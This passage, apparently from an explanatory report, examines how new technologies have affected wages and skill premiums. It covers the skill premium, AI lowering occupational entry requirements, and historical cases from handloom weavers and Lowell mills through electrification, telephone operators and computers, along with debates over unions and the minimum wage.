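His example is graphic design. Designers trained for print had to learn to design for the web and then for phones, while most graphic arts schools were still teaching print. Employers were reluctant to pay for training that would soon be out of date or that employees could take to another job. The most talented designers taught themselves and built reputations that other employers could check. The top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high freelance rates, while the median designer's wage stayed flat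 for thirty years.

According to Bessen, standard skills help ordinary workers because more people can learn them. Employers also start to compete for workers who have these skills, which are useful anywhere. Factory wages during the Industrial Revolution stagnated for decades and rose sharply only after skills and training had become standard. The best designers' premium could therefore shrink because the median designer's pay catches up, without the best designers earning any less.

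Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo built a model of the whole economy on a similar idea in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Graduates learn new technologies faster than other workers, but lose that advantage as the technologies become standard and other workers can use them. The premium therefore depends on the ages of the technologies in use. The researchers traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the jobs tied to a technology require a degree when the technology is new, and 34 percent do 80 years later.

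Suppose half of an economy's jobs involve brand-new technologies and half involve 80-year-old ones, so about 46 percent of all jobs require a degree. If a burst of invention raises the share of jobs involving new technologies to three quarters, the share requiring a degree rises to about 51 percent. That share falls again when the burst ends and the technologies age, even if nobody goes back to school.

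By one count, inventors created 25 to 30 new technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. With these numbers, the model produces a 32 percent rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2010, followed by a levelling-off. It also accounts for about half of the extra rise among young workers, who learn new technologies faster, and for most of the extra rise in cities, where new technologies arrive first. In this model the plateau follows from the slowdown in invention, while the race model needs a change in its demand trend to fit it.

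The figures on degrees come from job advertisements from 2011 to 2023, so they compare old and new technologies at about the same time. Technologies from the 1940s may never have needed as many graduates as recent ones do. The counts also depend on which technologies appear in patents and on Wikipedia.

Economists who measure skill by degrees can easily mistake standardisation for weak demand. The Cleveland Fed suggests that high schools now teach more of the skills that technology requires, and that simpler machinery has opened some jobs to people without degrees. If a high-school graduate learns to run a database, the supply of that skill grows but the supply of college graduates doesn't. Economists using the race formula would then estimate slower growth in the demand for graduates, though employers may want database skills as much as ever.

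### When the systems are built

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that demand for skill began to fall around 2000. In their model, a new technology is useful only after skilled people have built the systems and organisations that go with it. Firms need many skilled people during the build-up and fewer afterwards, when the work is mostly maintenance.

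Suppose an economy runs 100 computer systems, a tenth of which wear out each year, and building one takes a specialist a year. Replacing them keeps 10 specialists busy. If firms double the number of systems over ten years by adding 10 a year, they need 20 specialists in the first year, 10 for new systems and 10 for replacements. In the last year they need 29, because 19 systems have to be replaced. Once the expansion ends, replacing a tenth of the 200 systems takes only 20 specialists. Demand for specialists therefore drops by almost a third in a year, although the technology is in wider use than ever, and the premium for their skill can fall without anyone else learning it.

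The evidence is mostly about occupations. Employment in managerial, professional and technical jobs grew strongly in the 1980s and 1990s and then stalled, while the number of graduates kept rising. Graduates increasingly took jobs that less-educated people used to do, pushing some of those people into lower-skilled jobs or out of work. Because this hurts the wages of both graduates and less-educated workers, the college premium can hold up even while graduates do worse.

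Other researchers agree that demand for graduates changed but disagree about when, by how much and why. Autor and colleagues place the slowdown in the early 1990s, when firms were still rapidly installing computers, and find that demand grew more slowly but did not fall. Azar and his co-authors estimate that the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates since 1914 came only after 2022. However, these estimates count degrees, so they could miss graduates moving into less skilled work.

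The Cleveland Fed's estimates show the relative efficiency of graduates levelling off around 2000, which partly supports the reversal. But investment in equipment grew about as fast after 2000 as before, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the new technology had already been built. Katz cites David Deming's finding that demand rose for people who combine analytical with social skills, so employers may have changed which skills they wanted. He also cites work by Jonathan Vogel in which the slowdown in demand since the 1990s is smaller after accounting for the minimum wage. A model that omits the minimum wage may attribute to technology a rise in the premium in the 1980s that came from falling wages at the bottom.

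Job advertisements provide some evidence that demand for graduates weakened. According to McKay, employers posted 1.2 online vacancies requiring a degree for every one that didn't in 2010, but only 0.6 in 2020. The ratio may have fallen partly because employers of less-educated workers moved their advertising online.

The fall in the premium since 2022 could be an early sign that AI is reducing demand for graduates' skills. Azar and his co-authors found that wages grew more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure, where many graduates work, and that this accounts for roughly 28 percent of the fall. They do not present the link as causal, and Marginal Revolution doubts that AI is driving the change. Even if the link is causal, other factors explain almost three quarters of the fall.

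### Whether AI speeds up the catch-up

Schools raise the supply of a skill by training people to meet an occupation's requirements, and AI might raise it by lowering those requirements. Hosseini and Lichtinger give the example of nurse practitioners who, with an AI system's guidance, could handle parts of a diagnosis that used to need a physician.

To measure this across the American economy, researchers had language models score how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without an AI assistant. From these scores, and after removing the tasks that AI could do alone, they calculated a new entry requirement for each of 923 occupations and counted how many more workers would meet it. Occupations with nearly the same AI exposure differed widely in how many newcomers could enter.

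An occupation's pay follows the same logic as the race formula. Suppose customers' elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is 2, and AI makes each worker 20 log points more productive. If no new workers enter the occupation, the wage rises by (2 − 1) × 20/2 = 10 log points. If the number of workers grows by 10 log points, the wage rises by only 5, and if it grows by 30, the wage falls by 5.

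Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that the pool of qualified workers grows most in occupations somewhat below the top. Few people are close to qualifying as a surgeon, so even a large drop in the requirement lets in hardly anyone. But productivity gains keep rising with expertise. In their simulation, pay rises sharply at the top, and scarcity pay falls in the upper-middle occupations. Low-paid occupations gain little from AI directly, but their wages rise because some of their workers leave for better jobs. Overall, productivity gains outweigh the effect of easier entry, and inequality between occupations increases.

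One simulation covers the entry effect alone and allows for the time it takes to retrain. A nurse, for example, can retrain as a doctor far more easily than as a lawyer, even if both professions require similar expertise. Easier entry lowers inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, with roughly 80 percent of the drop coming within nine years. The high-school movement took about fifty years to bring down the white-collar premium, so by this estimate AI could make the catch-up much faster, though its effect on inequality would be modest.

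Nine years is probably too short, because Hosseini and Lichtinger do not model how quickly people adopt AI. They also hold the list of tasks and occupations fixed, so no new specialities appear for experienced workers to move into. The expertise scores come from language models' judgments about what an assistant would make easier, which nobody can yet check directly. A 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, gives the mechanism some support. It found that in 39 countries after the release of ChatGPT, the pay offered in job advertisements rose where automation left the more expert tasks to people, but not where it removed those tasks.

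## The record of factories, steam and electricity

Job advertisements since the release of ChatGPT cover only a few years of adjustment, but historians can trace how looms, steam engines and electric motors affected pay over a century or more. Power looms and automatic telephone exchanges are not general-purpose technologies, because each did one kind of work. But they ran on water, steam or electric power, and their records show losses among particular groups of workers that don't show up in economy-wide averages.

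### Spinning machines, power looms and the handloom weavers

By the 1770s English inventors had developed machines that made yarn far cheaper. Over the following decades, women across the country lost their work spinning by hand in their cottages. Men who wove at handlooms did well because they were still needed to turn the new yarn into cloth.

In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) calculated weavers' incomes by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's expenses from the price of cloth. In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about as much as a building labourer. Weavers' pay surged from the late 1790s and peaked at two or three times a labourer's. In a 2017 revision of the paper, Allen estimated that there were about 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820.

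Spinning machines replaced spinners but complemented weavers. Weavers' pay rose because the machines made their existing skill scarce, not because they had learned to direct the technology. For weavers, higher pay came before displacement, the reverse of the claimed order.

High pay also made the weavers worth replacing. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, it laid about 35 threads a minute across the cloth, while a good handloom weaver laid 65. It could compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women they hired less than handloom weavers earned. Another new machine, which coated the yarn with flour paste before it reached the loom, let a weaver and an assistant run two looms.

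Allen calculated that, at the prices of 1800–14, a power loom had to run at 36 to 38 threads a minute to earn the 10 to 15 percent return that investors expected. If handloom weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a standard piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and the loom would have needed about 64 threads a minute just to break even. Looms did not reach that speed until around 1822. Ulster's linen industry gives the calculation some support. Power looms could weave linen with minor changes, but manufacturers there still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when labour was cheap, and switched after the Famine pushed wages up. Both cases fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that firms tend to automate tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

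Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, and their numbers fell soon afterwards. By the middle of the century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver. Women in the mills earned most of the pay for tending power looms. This is the clearest case here of workers losing when a machine takes over their tasks.

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) stress that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. They argue that automation raises pay only when new tasks appear or other sectors hire enough people, and that workers also need enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

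### Engels' pause

Handloom weavers were an extreme case, but the average British worker also gained little for decades. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared growth in output per worker with growth in real wages. He named these decades of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

| Period | Output per worker | Average real wage |
|---|---|---|
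| 1780–1840 | up 46% | up 12% |
| 1840–1900 | up 90% | up 123% |

Over the 120 years, output per worker rose 2.8-fold and wages 2.5-fold, so wages eventually almost caught up. But they only began to rise steadily around 1840, when somebody who had started work at 15 in 1800 was 55.

The two periods look like the claimed sequence of losses first and gains later, but Allen explains them by the supply of capital, not by skill. The new factories, machines and cities needed more capital than Britain had. This shortage raised the profit rate from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth, and reduced labour's share of income from about 60 percent to about half. Owners saved and invested part of their higher profits. By about 1850 there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then grew with productivity.

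Allen's model also depends on the rapid population growth of the period to reproduce the pause in wages. When he removed that growth from the simulation, wages hardly lagged behind output. The model reproduces the pause and the recovery without any worker learning to direct a machine, so the history of average wages cannot show that directing skills caused the recovery.

Some economic historians doubt that the pause was so pronounced. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages grew faster than in Allen's figures, though Allen replies that Clark's series also contains a pause. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of income changed little. He distinguishes what a wage buys the worker from what it costs the employer relative to the product's price. Suppose a mill raises wages by 10 percent, the price of its cloth stays the same and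 the price of bread rises by 10 percent. An hour of work now costs the mill 10 percent more, measured in cloth, but the worker can buy no more bread.

ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, summarizes Crafts's working paper as finding that wages rose by 12 percent and output per worker by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. On these figures, workers gained little mainly because the new machines had not yet made the whole economy much more productive. Crafts's and Allen's accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different years and the largest gap in Allen's data comes after 1800.

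### Learning to tend looms in Lowell

The wages of power-loom weavers are a better test of whether directing a machine pays. A power loom raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, threw the shuttle between them and pressed each new thread into place. The weaver still replaced empty bobbins, mended broken threads and tried to catch faults before they ruined the cloth. Beginners might keep a loom running only 20 percent of the time.

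In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) used the payroll records of one weaving room in Lowell, Massachusetts, from 1833 to 1855. The room had the same 144 looms throughout, so he could separate the effect of the weavers' learning from the effect of better machines.

In 1842, during a depression, the Lowell mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers could not keep up, so managers slowed the looms by about 15 percent. The weavers took about a year and a half to get back to the old speed. Between 1835 and 1855 the average number of looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4, while each loom went on producing just under four yards an hour. A weaver's hourly output therefore rose from about 7 yards to 13, or 2.9 percent a year. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of that growth to inventions and about 0.1 to the mills using more machinery as wages rose,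 which leaves learning to explain most of the growth.

As in Kremer's model, automating part of the work made the rest more valuable. Suppose a loom can weave four yards an hour, and a weaver learns to keep it running 75 percent of the time instead of 60. The extra skill adds 0.6 yards an hour with one loom and 2.4 with four. In *The Origins of Task-Biased Technical Change*, Bessen finds in records of individual weavers that mechanisation made some of their skills unnecessary and raised the return to the others.

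Weavers at the time received little of that return. Their hourly wage rose only 9.6 percent between 1835 and 1855, while their output rose about 80 percent. The mills paid by the piece and had cut the rate by 28 percent by early 1843. At the new rate, a weaver who kept three looms at full speed would have earned 1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08 times as much as before, but only 1.5 × 0.85 × 0.72 ≈ 0.92 times as much while the looms ran slowly.

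Some historians have concluded that the mills simply made weavers work harder. Bessen replies that output per loom should then have been highest in the summer of 1842, when weavers ran three looms at the old piece rate. Instead it fell, and it recovered only after the rate had been cut and the weavers had gained more experience. Effort may still have mattered, since running a third loom well probably took both effort and experience.

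Learning was expensive for the mills as well. Bessen estimates that they lost about 10,500 yards of cloth when training a beginner on three looms, compared with 2,800 yards on two. The training became worthwhile only once cloth was cheap relative to wages and weavers stayed longer. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that before 1842 most Lowell weavers were literate farm girls working there temporarily. Afterwards the mills hired more local people, including Irish immigrants and workers who could not read. Literate weavers learned faster, but local ones stayed longer, and the advantage of literacy shrank over time. Nelson and Phelps would have expected schooling to matter most while the technique was new.

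Weavers' hourly pay in Lowell changed little between 1830 and 1860 and had tripled by 1910, according to Bessen's *How Technology Has Affected Wages for the Past 200 Years* (2015). Mills did not compete for experienced weavers until after the Civil War, so the delay fits his argument that pay rises only once a skill is standard.

Part of the tripling of weavers' pay was general wage growth, since even unskilled wages more than doubled over the nineteenth century. But Bessen notes that weavers' pay rose sharply relative to other workers' late in the century, so general growth cannot explain all of it. He also attributes part of the rise to more machinery per worker, better opportunities for women and, later, unions.

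The order therefore fits the claim, but higher pay came about half a century after automation and went to different people. A weaver who was 17 in 1842 was 35 in 1860, and pay had still not risen. Weavers also had only a limited part in directing the technology. They coordinated several machines and judged the cloth, while managers decided what to weave and how many looms each person had.

By one estimate, power looms eventually removed 98 percent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. The number of factory weavers still grew over the century, because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. Factories also took over work that people had done at home, so the growth in factory jobs overstates the growth in total weaving jobs.

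### American factories and the hand and machine labor study

Weaving is one trade, and its history might be unusual. In the 1890s the United States Department of Labor collected evidence on hundreds of products for *Hand and Machine Labor*, a study published in 1899. For each product, its agents listed every step in making it by hand and every step in making it by machine, and recorded who did each step, how long it took and what powered the tools. Economists today rarely get such a direct comparison of tasks before and after automation.

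Machines and the division of labour could greatly raise output per worker. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) cite an example from gunmaking in which one worker with hand tools shaped and fitted one musket stock in a ten-hour day. Three workers who used specialised machines and divided the steps among themselves finished 125 to 150, or 40 to 50 each.

*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) compared the time each operation took by hand and in the factory. Factories used steam or another source of power in about half of the operations, but powered machinery explained only a quarter to a third of their overall advantage. Dividing the work into smaller steps and producing in larger volumes also mattered, just as rearranging the factory floor later did when factories adopted electric motors. Most factory steps had a counterpart in the hand method, which supports the view that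 early machines took over existing tasks, although factories also reorganised the work at the same time.

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) also found in *De-skilling* that, in almost 36 percent of operations, semi-skilled machine operators and labourers did a larger share of the work in the factory than in the artisan's shop. Usually one skill level replaced the other completely. Skilled artisans thus lost many tasks, but the study compares operations, so it does not show where the artisans went or what they earned afterwards.

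Some employers chose machines with this result in mind. Martin Brown and Peter Philips described in 1986 how American canneries adopted machines that less skilled workers could run, partly to reduce the pay and bargaining power of skilled canners. Horrocks's loom became profitable for a similar reason.

Katz and Margo, in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (2014), counted occupations instead of operations and found a different pattern. In nineteenth-century manufacturing, the share of artisans, in the middle of the skill range, fell. The shares of lower-skilled machine operators and labourers rose, as did the share of higher-skilled white-collar workers such as clerks and managers. In the whole economy, the share of low-skill jobs fell from 1850, the middle-skill share held steady and the high-skill share grew. Brugger and Gehrke (2018) likewise argue that industrialisation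 de-skilled a large part of the workforce while raising demand for a smaller, highly skilled group.

Katz and Margo's wage records suggest that demand for white-collar workers was growing faster than supply well before the Civil War, so clerks' relative pay was already rising while factories were still replacing artisans. That contradicts the claim that higher pay for new skills follows displacement, at least when the claim is tested on a whole industry. The records also don't show how much clerks and managers were directing the new machinery, because larger factories would have needed many of them whatever powered the machines.

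### Electric motors and educated workers

Steam-powered factories mostly replaced skilled workers with less skilled ones, and electricity seems to have reversed that. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explained why in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998). They divided factory work into setting up and maintaining machines, which takes skill, and using the machines to make things, which takes less. Moving from an artisan's shop to a factory or assembly line creates a lot of the less skilled work. Batch methods, as in mixing paint, and continuous processes, as in refining oil, remove much of it because few people handle the product between stages. The skilled work of maintaining the equipment remains.

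Goldin and Katz compared American manufacturing industries between 1909 and 1929. Industries that had more capital per worker and bought more of their power as electricity paid their blue-collar workers substantially more. In 1940 they also employed better-educated blue-collar workers. That year, 27.6 percent of blue-collar men aged 18 to 34 nationwide had finished twelve years of school, and they were concentrated in industries such as petroleum refining, dairy products, paint and chemicals. The link between capital and demand for skill was about as strong in 1909–19 as in the 1980s, when personal computers were arriving.

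This supports the idea that pay rises for people who can run a new technology, though the comparison has weaknesses. Industries with expensive equipment may pay well for other reasons, such as high profits or the cost of losing an experienced worker. The schooling figures also come from the end of the Depression, when employers could pick educated applicants for almost any job.

The premium for a high-school diploma still fell over these decades, largely because the high school movement increased the supply of graduates. The claim's last statement, that a gain lasts until others learn the skill, implies that the supply of skilled workers grows after their pay rises. Here supply and demand grew at the same time, so electrification could raise demand for educated workers without raising their premium.

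Goldin and Katz measured skill by schooling and pay. Rowena Gray, in *Taking Technology to Task* (2013), looked instead at tasks, using official descriptions of each occupation. She found that electrification raised demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones, but reduced demand for jobs that relied on dexterity, which had filled the middle of the skill range. Electricity therefore lowered the demand for skill among production workers, while raising it across manufacturing as a whole. Planning and dealing with people are closer to directing a technology than anything a Lowell weaver did, but the workers who lost jobs that relied on dexterity were not necessarily the ones who gained the new jobs.

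In Sweden, which electrified early with hydroelectric power, less educated workers gained more. Economic historians who compared places that got electricity earlier and later found that the new jobs went mainly to workers with only primary schooling, and that inequality fell. *More Power to the People* (2021), by Jakob Molinder, Tobias Karlsson and Kerstin Enflo, reported that strikes became more common where electricity arrived. Most took place in growing industries, where workers were demanding better terms, and few involved workers displaced by machines.

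The Swedish and American findings can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Goldin and Katz compared industries within manufacturing, which showed where educated workers were in demand. A comparison of places also includes people who left farm work for a factory, and a farmhand with primary schooling could gain from that move even if the best-paid factory jobs went to people with more schooling. Workers in Sweden also seem to have had enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Acemoglu and Johnson consider such power essential, and handloom weavers lacked it.

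### Telephone operators

Weavers and factory hands kept some tasks after the machines arrived, but telephone operators entirely lost their main task, which was connecting calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Automatic exchanges made the connections, and callers did the remaining work, unpaid, by dialing the number themselves.

The first automatic telephone exchange in the United States opened in 1892, but AT&T, which dominated the country's network, did not begin converting its exchanges until 1919. By 1940 more than half of the network was automatic. In 1920 about 2 percent of working American women were telephone operators, and the job was especially common among young white women born in the United States.

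Cities switched to dialling at different times, which let James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compare young women in cities that had just switched with those in cities that had not (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024). After a switch, the number of young operators in a city immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

Young women who reached working age after the switch were no less likely to have a job than those elsewhere. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid service jobs, for example in restaurants. Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked their census records across a decade and found that they were more likely to have stopped working and, if still working, to be in lower-paying occupations.

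Few studies of past automation follow individuals in this way, and this one supports the claim that displaced workers lose. Counting only jobs would have hidden the loss, because new entrants filled other occupations as fast as operator jobs disappeared. The evidence that directing the technology raises pay is weaker. Telephone companies gave the work of installing and repairing exchanges almost entirely to men, so any premium for that skill would have gone to people who had never worked a switchboard. The typists and secretaries worked with other office technologies, and their jobs came from the growth of offices.

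### How long each step took

The table gives approximate dates for each case. The higher pay did not go to a large share of the displaced workers in any case. Women who spun by hand did not become handloom weavers, and few handloom weavers were still young enough to benefit when wages rose after 1840.

| Technology | First used | Workers lose the task | Pay rises | Who got the higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
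| Spinning machines, Britain | 1770s | From the 1780s, hand spinners | 1790s to about 1815 | Handloom weavers, whose skill was already old |
| Power loom, Britain | 1803 | 1820s, handloom weavers | After 1840, for the average worker | Mostly a later generation in other jobs |
| Power loom, New England | 1810s | No figures for hand weavers | After the Civil War | Later mill weavers |
| Powered factory machinery, United States | Early 1800s | Through the 1800s, artisans | Before 1860 | Clerks and managers |
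| Electric motors, United States | 1883 | 1890s to 1920s, workers in dexterous jobs | By 1909–29, in electrified industries | Educated factory workers |
| Automatic telephone exchange, United States | 1892 | 1919 to 1940, operators | No rise found | Not the operators, and later women took other jobs |

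## The record of computers

American companies began running payrolls on mainframe computers in the 1950s, but routine work kept growing across the economy through the 1960s and began to shrink only in the 1970s. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) measured this reversal in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* and asked what people did instead. They counted work as routine if it follows explicit rules, as payroll does.

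Autor and colleagues took their information about jobs from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government handbook whose examiners visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations. They combined these scores with records of how many people worked in each occupation between 1960 and 1998. They scaled each score so that the average worker in 1960 scored 50 out of 100.

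| Kind of task | What the score measured | Change in points, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine, interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Non-routine, analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Routine, cognitive | Working to set limits or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine, manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |

The score for directing, controlling and planning rose most. It is highest in managerial jobs, so it is only a rough measure of how much people were directing computers.

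Industries that relied heavily on routine work in 1960 tended to adopt computers fastest. If routine tasks made up 10 percentage points more of one industry's work than another's, about 13 percentage points more of its workers used a computer in 1997. The routine share explains only a tenth of the differences between industries, so many other things affected adoption. From the 1970s through the 1990s, tasks also changed most where computer use grew fastest. This was not true in the 1960s, so these industries do not seem to have been changing in this way before computers spread.

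Firms replaced high-school graduates with college graduates, and the work of high-school graduates also shifted in the same direction. The growth of computer use accounts for all of the shift in high-school graduates' work.

### Routine pay and the price of computing

Autor and colleagues explain these changes with a formula for output:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

R is the routine work that people do, C is the routine work that computers do, N is non-routine work, and β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. The formula adds R and C because a computer can do any routine task in a person's place. Firms therefore pay people no more for routine work than a computer would cost. Non-routine work is worth more when more routine work supports it. For example, a lawyer's argument is better after a thorough search of past cases.

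Suppose β is one half and both kinds of work pay $20 an hour. If the price of computing halves, routine pay falls to $10, and firms buy so much more computing that non-routine pay doubles to $40. A clerk who is half as productive at non-routine work as the people already doing it can switch and still earn $20. A clerk who is a third as productive would earn about $13, which is more than the $10 for routine work but a third less than before.

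In this model, a single cause lowers routine pay and raises non-routine pay at the same time. The higher pay does not shrink as clerks switch to non-routine work, because firms buy enough extra computing to keep everybody equally productive. The model therefore gives no reason to expect replacement to come before higher pay, or the gain to end when other people learn the work.

Routine work in the United States did start to decline in the 1970s, while the college premium climbed only after 1980. But the surge of new graduates in the 1970s is a simpler explanation for the delay. Non-routine work had also been growing since at least 1960, at first mainly because the industries that needed a lot of it were expanding.

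### Changes inside occupations

In 1976 an American government guide to careers described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 the same guide described them as training new staff, doing research on the internet and learning to operate new office technologies. *The Nature of Technological Change 1960–2016* also reports that secretaries spent less time typing and more time planning and communicating, a change that a count of secretaries would not show.

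Autor and colleagues could see some of the change within occupations because examiners had revisited many of them between 1977 and 1991. Occupations that quickly adopted computers shifted from routine cognitive work toward analytic and interactive work. The estimate of how much computers raised demand for graduates depends heavily on this evidence. When Autor and colleagues count only the movement of workers between occupations, the changes they link to computers explain 20 to 25 percent of the rise in demand from 1970 to 1998. When they also count changes within occupations, and look only at 1980 to 1998, the share is 60 to 90 percent. They call the calculation illustrative. It treats computers as the cause of the new tasks, although firms decide on both together.

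A series of German surveys asked workers what they did in their jobs. Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, used them to show that work in West German occupations had become more complex since 1979, most of all in the occupations that computerised fastest. Changes within occupations accounted for about 36 percent of the rise in workers' education. An earlier draft, Spitz-Oener (2004), *Are Skill Requirements in the Workplace Rising?*, had put the figure at about 50 percent. The draft also found a shift toward analytical and interactive work among people of the same age, and among people with the same education, within the same occupation, so younger or better-educated recruits cannot fully explain the change.

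The exact size of the German change is uncertain. According to *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, the survey questions about tasks are hard to compare from year to year, and the results may depend on which questions a researcher picks. Both countries' data describe what people did at work but don't show whether they earned more for it.

### Computers, pencils and pay

In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger tried to measure the pay premium for computer use directly. He used American surveys from 1984 and 1989 that asked people whether they used a computer at work, and found that computer users earned 10 to 15 percent more than non-users with similar schooling and experience. Graduates were more likely to use a computer, so a premium for computer use would also widen the pay gap between graduates and other workers.

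Suppose using a computer adds 15 percent to pay. If the share of graduates who use one rises from 40 to 60 percent, their average pay rises by about 3 percent. If the share among other workers rises from 20 to 30 percent, their average pay rises by about 1.5 percent, and the pay gap between the two groups widens by about 1.5 percentage points. With the actual figures, Krueger estimated that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education in those years.

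John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 with the German surveys, which asked about many tools besides computers. German computer users earned a premium much like the American one, but so did people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils at work, and people who worked sitting down. Employers in the 1980s were not paying extra for the ability to use a pencil. Pencil users earned more because better-paid people tend to have desk jobs, where pencils are used, and the same reasoning applies to computers.

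Following individuals over time avoids much of this problem. Horst Entorf, Michel Gollac and Francis Kramarz did so for French workers in the early 1990s. Computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than others, but they were better paid even before they had computers. Using a computer raised their pay by about 2 percent.

That result rules out Krueger's premium as a reward for knowing how to use a computer, but computers may still have raised pay in other ways. A manager whose assistant runs the spreadsheets can make better decisions and earn more without using a computer. Kevin Lang made a version of this argument against DiNardo and Pischke in 2002, writing that computers can change the wages of people whose other skills they complement, whether or not those people use them. Computers also differ from pencils in how their users' tasks changed. Between 1979 and 1999, German computer users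 moved markedly toward analytical and interactive work, while pencil users did not.

### Firms, cities and broadband

If workers are rewarded for directing computers rather than operating them, the reward should appear in firms that reorganised around computers. In a 2002 study of about 300 large American firms, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt surveyed how much employees worked in teams and decided how to do their own jobs. They compared the answers with data on the firms' computers, staff and output between 1987 and 1994. Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralised work and better-educated staff, and computers raised output most in firms that had both. In a 2000 article, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms combining computers with decentralised work were about 5 percent more productive than firms that had neither. Firms that bought computers but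 kept their old organisation could end up worse off than if they had bought none.

Skilled workers in these firms did much of what this account calls directing. IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?* gives the example of aircraft designers, who once spent much of their time on hand calculations and blueprints. Software took over the drawing, and they now compare many more configurations. Still, good management may explain why some firms buy computers, trust their staff and hire graduates at the same time. The study also measured whom the firms employed, not whether individual employees' pay rose.

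In 2010, Paul Beaudry, Mark Doms and Ethan Lewis examined pay by comparing American cities between 1980 and 2000. Personal computers cost about the same in every city, while graduates' wages varied. In their model, a firm can keep its old method or switch to a computer-based one that needs more graduates and fewer other workers. The example below uses invented cities and wages to show this choice.

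| | City with many graduates | City with few graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, graduates | $24 | $30 |
| Hourly pay, others | $20 | $18 |
| Old method: 1 graduate, 3 others | $84 | $84 |
| Computer method: 2 graduates, 1 other, $10 of computing | $78 | $88 |

Firms in the city with many graduates switch first. They then compete for graduates, so the college premium there rises from a low 20 percent. Firms in the other city wait until computing gets cheaper. If its price fell from $10 to $5, the new method would cost them $83, and they would switch too.

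The record of American cities fits this account. Cities where graduates were plentiful and relatively low-paid adopted personal computers most intensively, and the return to education rose most there. Plentiful graduates had been keeping the premium down in these cities, so a researcher who looked only at 1980 wages would have predicted the opposite. But these cities were also gaining in finance, universities and other industries that pay educated workers more, which may explain part of the rise.

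Norway's broadband rollout offers a cleaner test. A public programme with limited funds extended access to different municipalities at different times in the 2000s, so whether a firm could get broadband in a given year depended partly on the rollout. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used these differences in 2015 and found that, as broadband arrived, pay and productivity rose for skilled workers and fell for unskilled workers. They thought the most likely reason was that broadband helped skilled workers with abstract tasks and replaced unskilled workers in routine ones.

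This is the strongest evidence from the computer era that the technology itself raised some people's pay. It does not show that the losses came before the gains, because both arrived together in the same places. The internet also moved some work to customers, as dialling had done with telephone calls. Travel websites nearly eliminated the travel agent by letting people search and book for themselves, according to IZA World of Labor.

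### Weaker unions and a lower minimum wage

Several economists doubt that computers did much to widen American pay gaps after 1980. David Card and John DiNardo made the best-known case for this view in 2002, noting that wage inequality rose mostly in the early 1980s and then levelled off, although computers kept improving and spreading through the 1990s. The fall in the real value of the minimum wage fits the timing better. Congress left the minimum at $3.35 an hour from January 1981 until April 1990, while prices rose by almost half, so it lost nearly a third of its value.

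Union membership also declined, from about 20 percent of American employees in 1983 to about 10 percent in 2024. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank partly funded by unions, still holds that policy and political institutions have shaped pay far more than technology. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) explain the institute's reasoning. They argue that the real cause of weak wage growth is employers' excess power. In models where employers can set wages, they say, a new technology by itself barely changes how the gains are divided, but employers with too much power can use it to claim a larger share. The Lowell mills did something similar when they cut piece rates as weavers took on more looms. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), who take the same side, had earlier disputed the evidence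 for the technological explanation, arguing that models built on computers and tasks do not account for the main changes in wages.

David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney answered Card and DiNardo in 2008 by examining the upper and lower halves of the wage distribution separately. The gap between the middle and the bottom widened in the 1980s and then stopped, roughly as one would expect if the falling minimum wage were the cause. The gap between the top and the middle kept widening from 1980 to 2005. Few people in the upper half earn close to the minimum wage, so its decline can hardly have caused that. Weaker unions are a more plausible cause, since many union members were in the middle.

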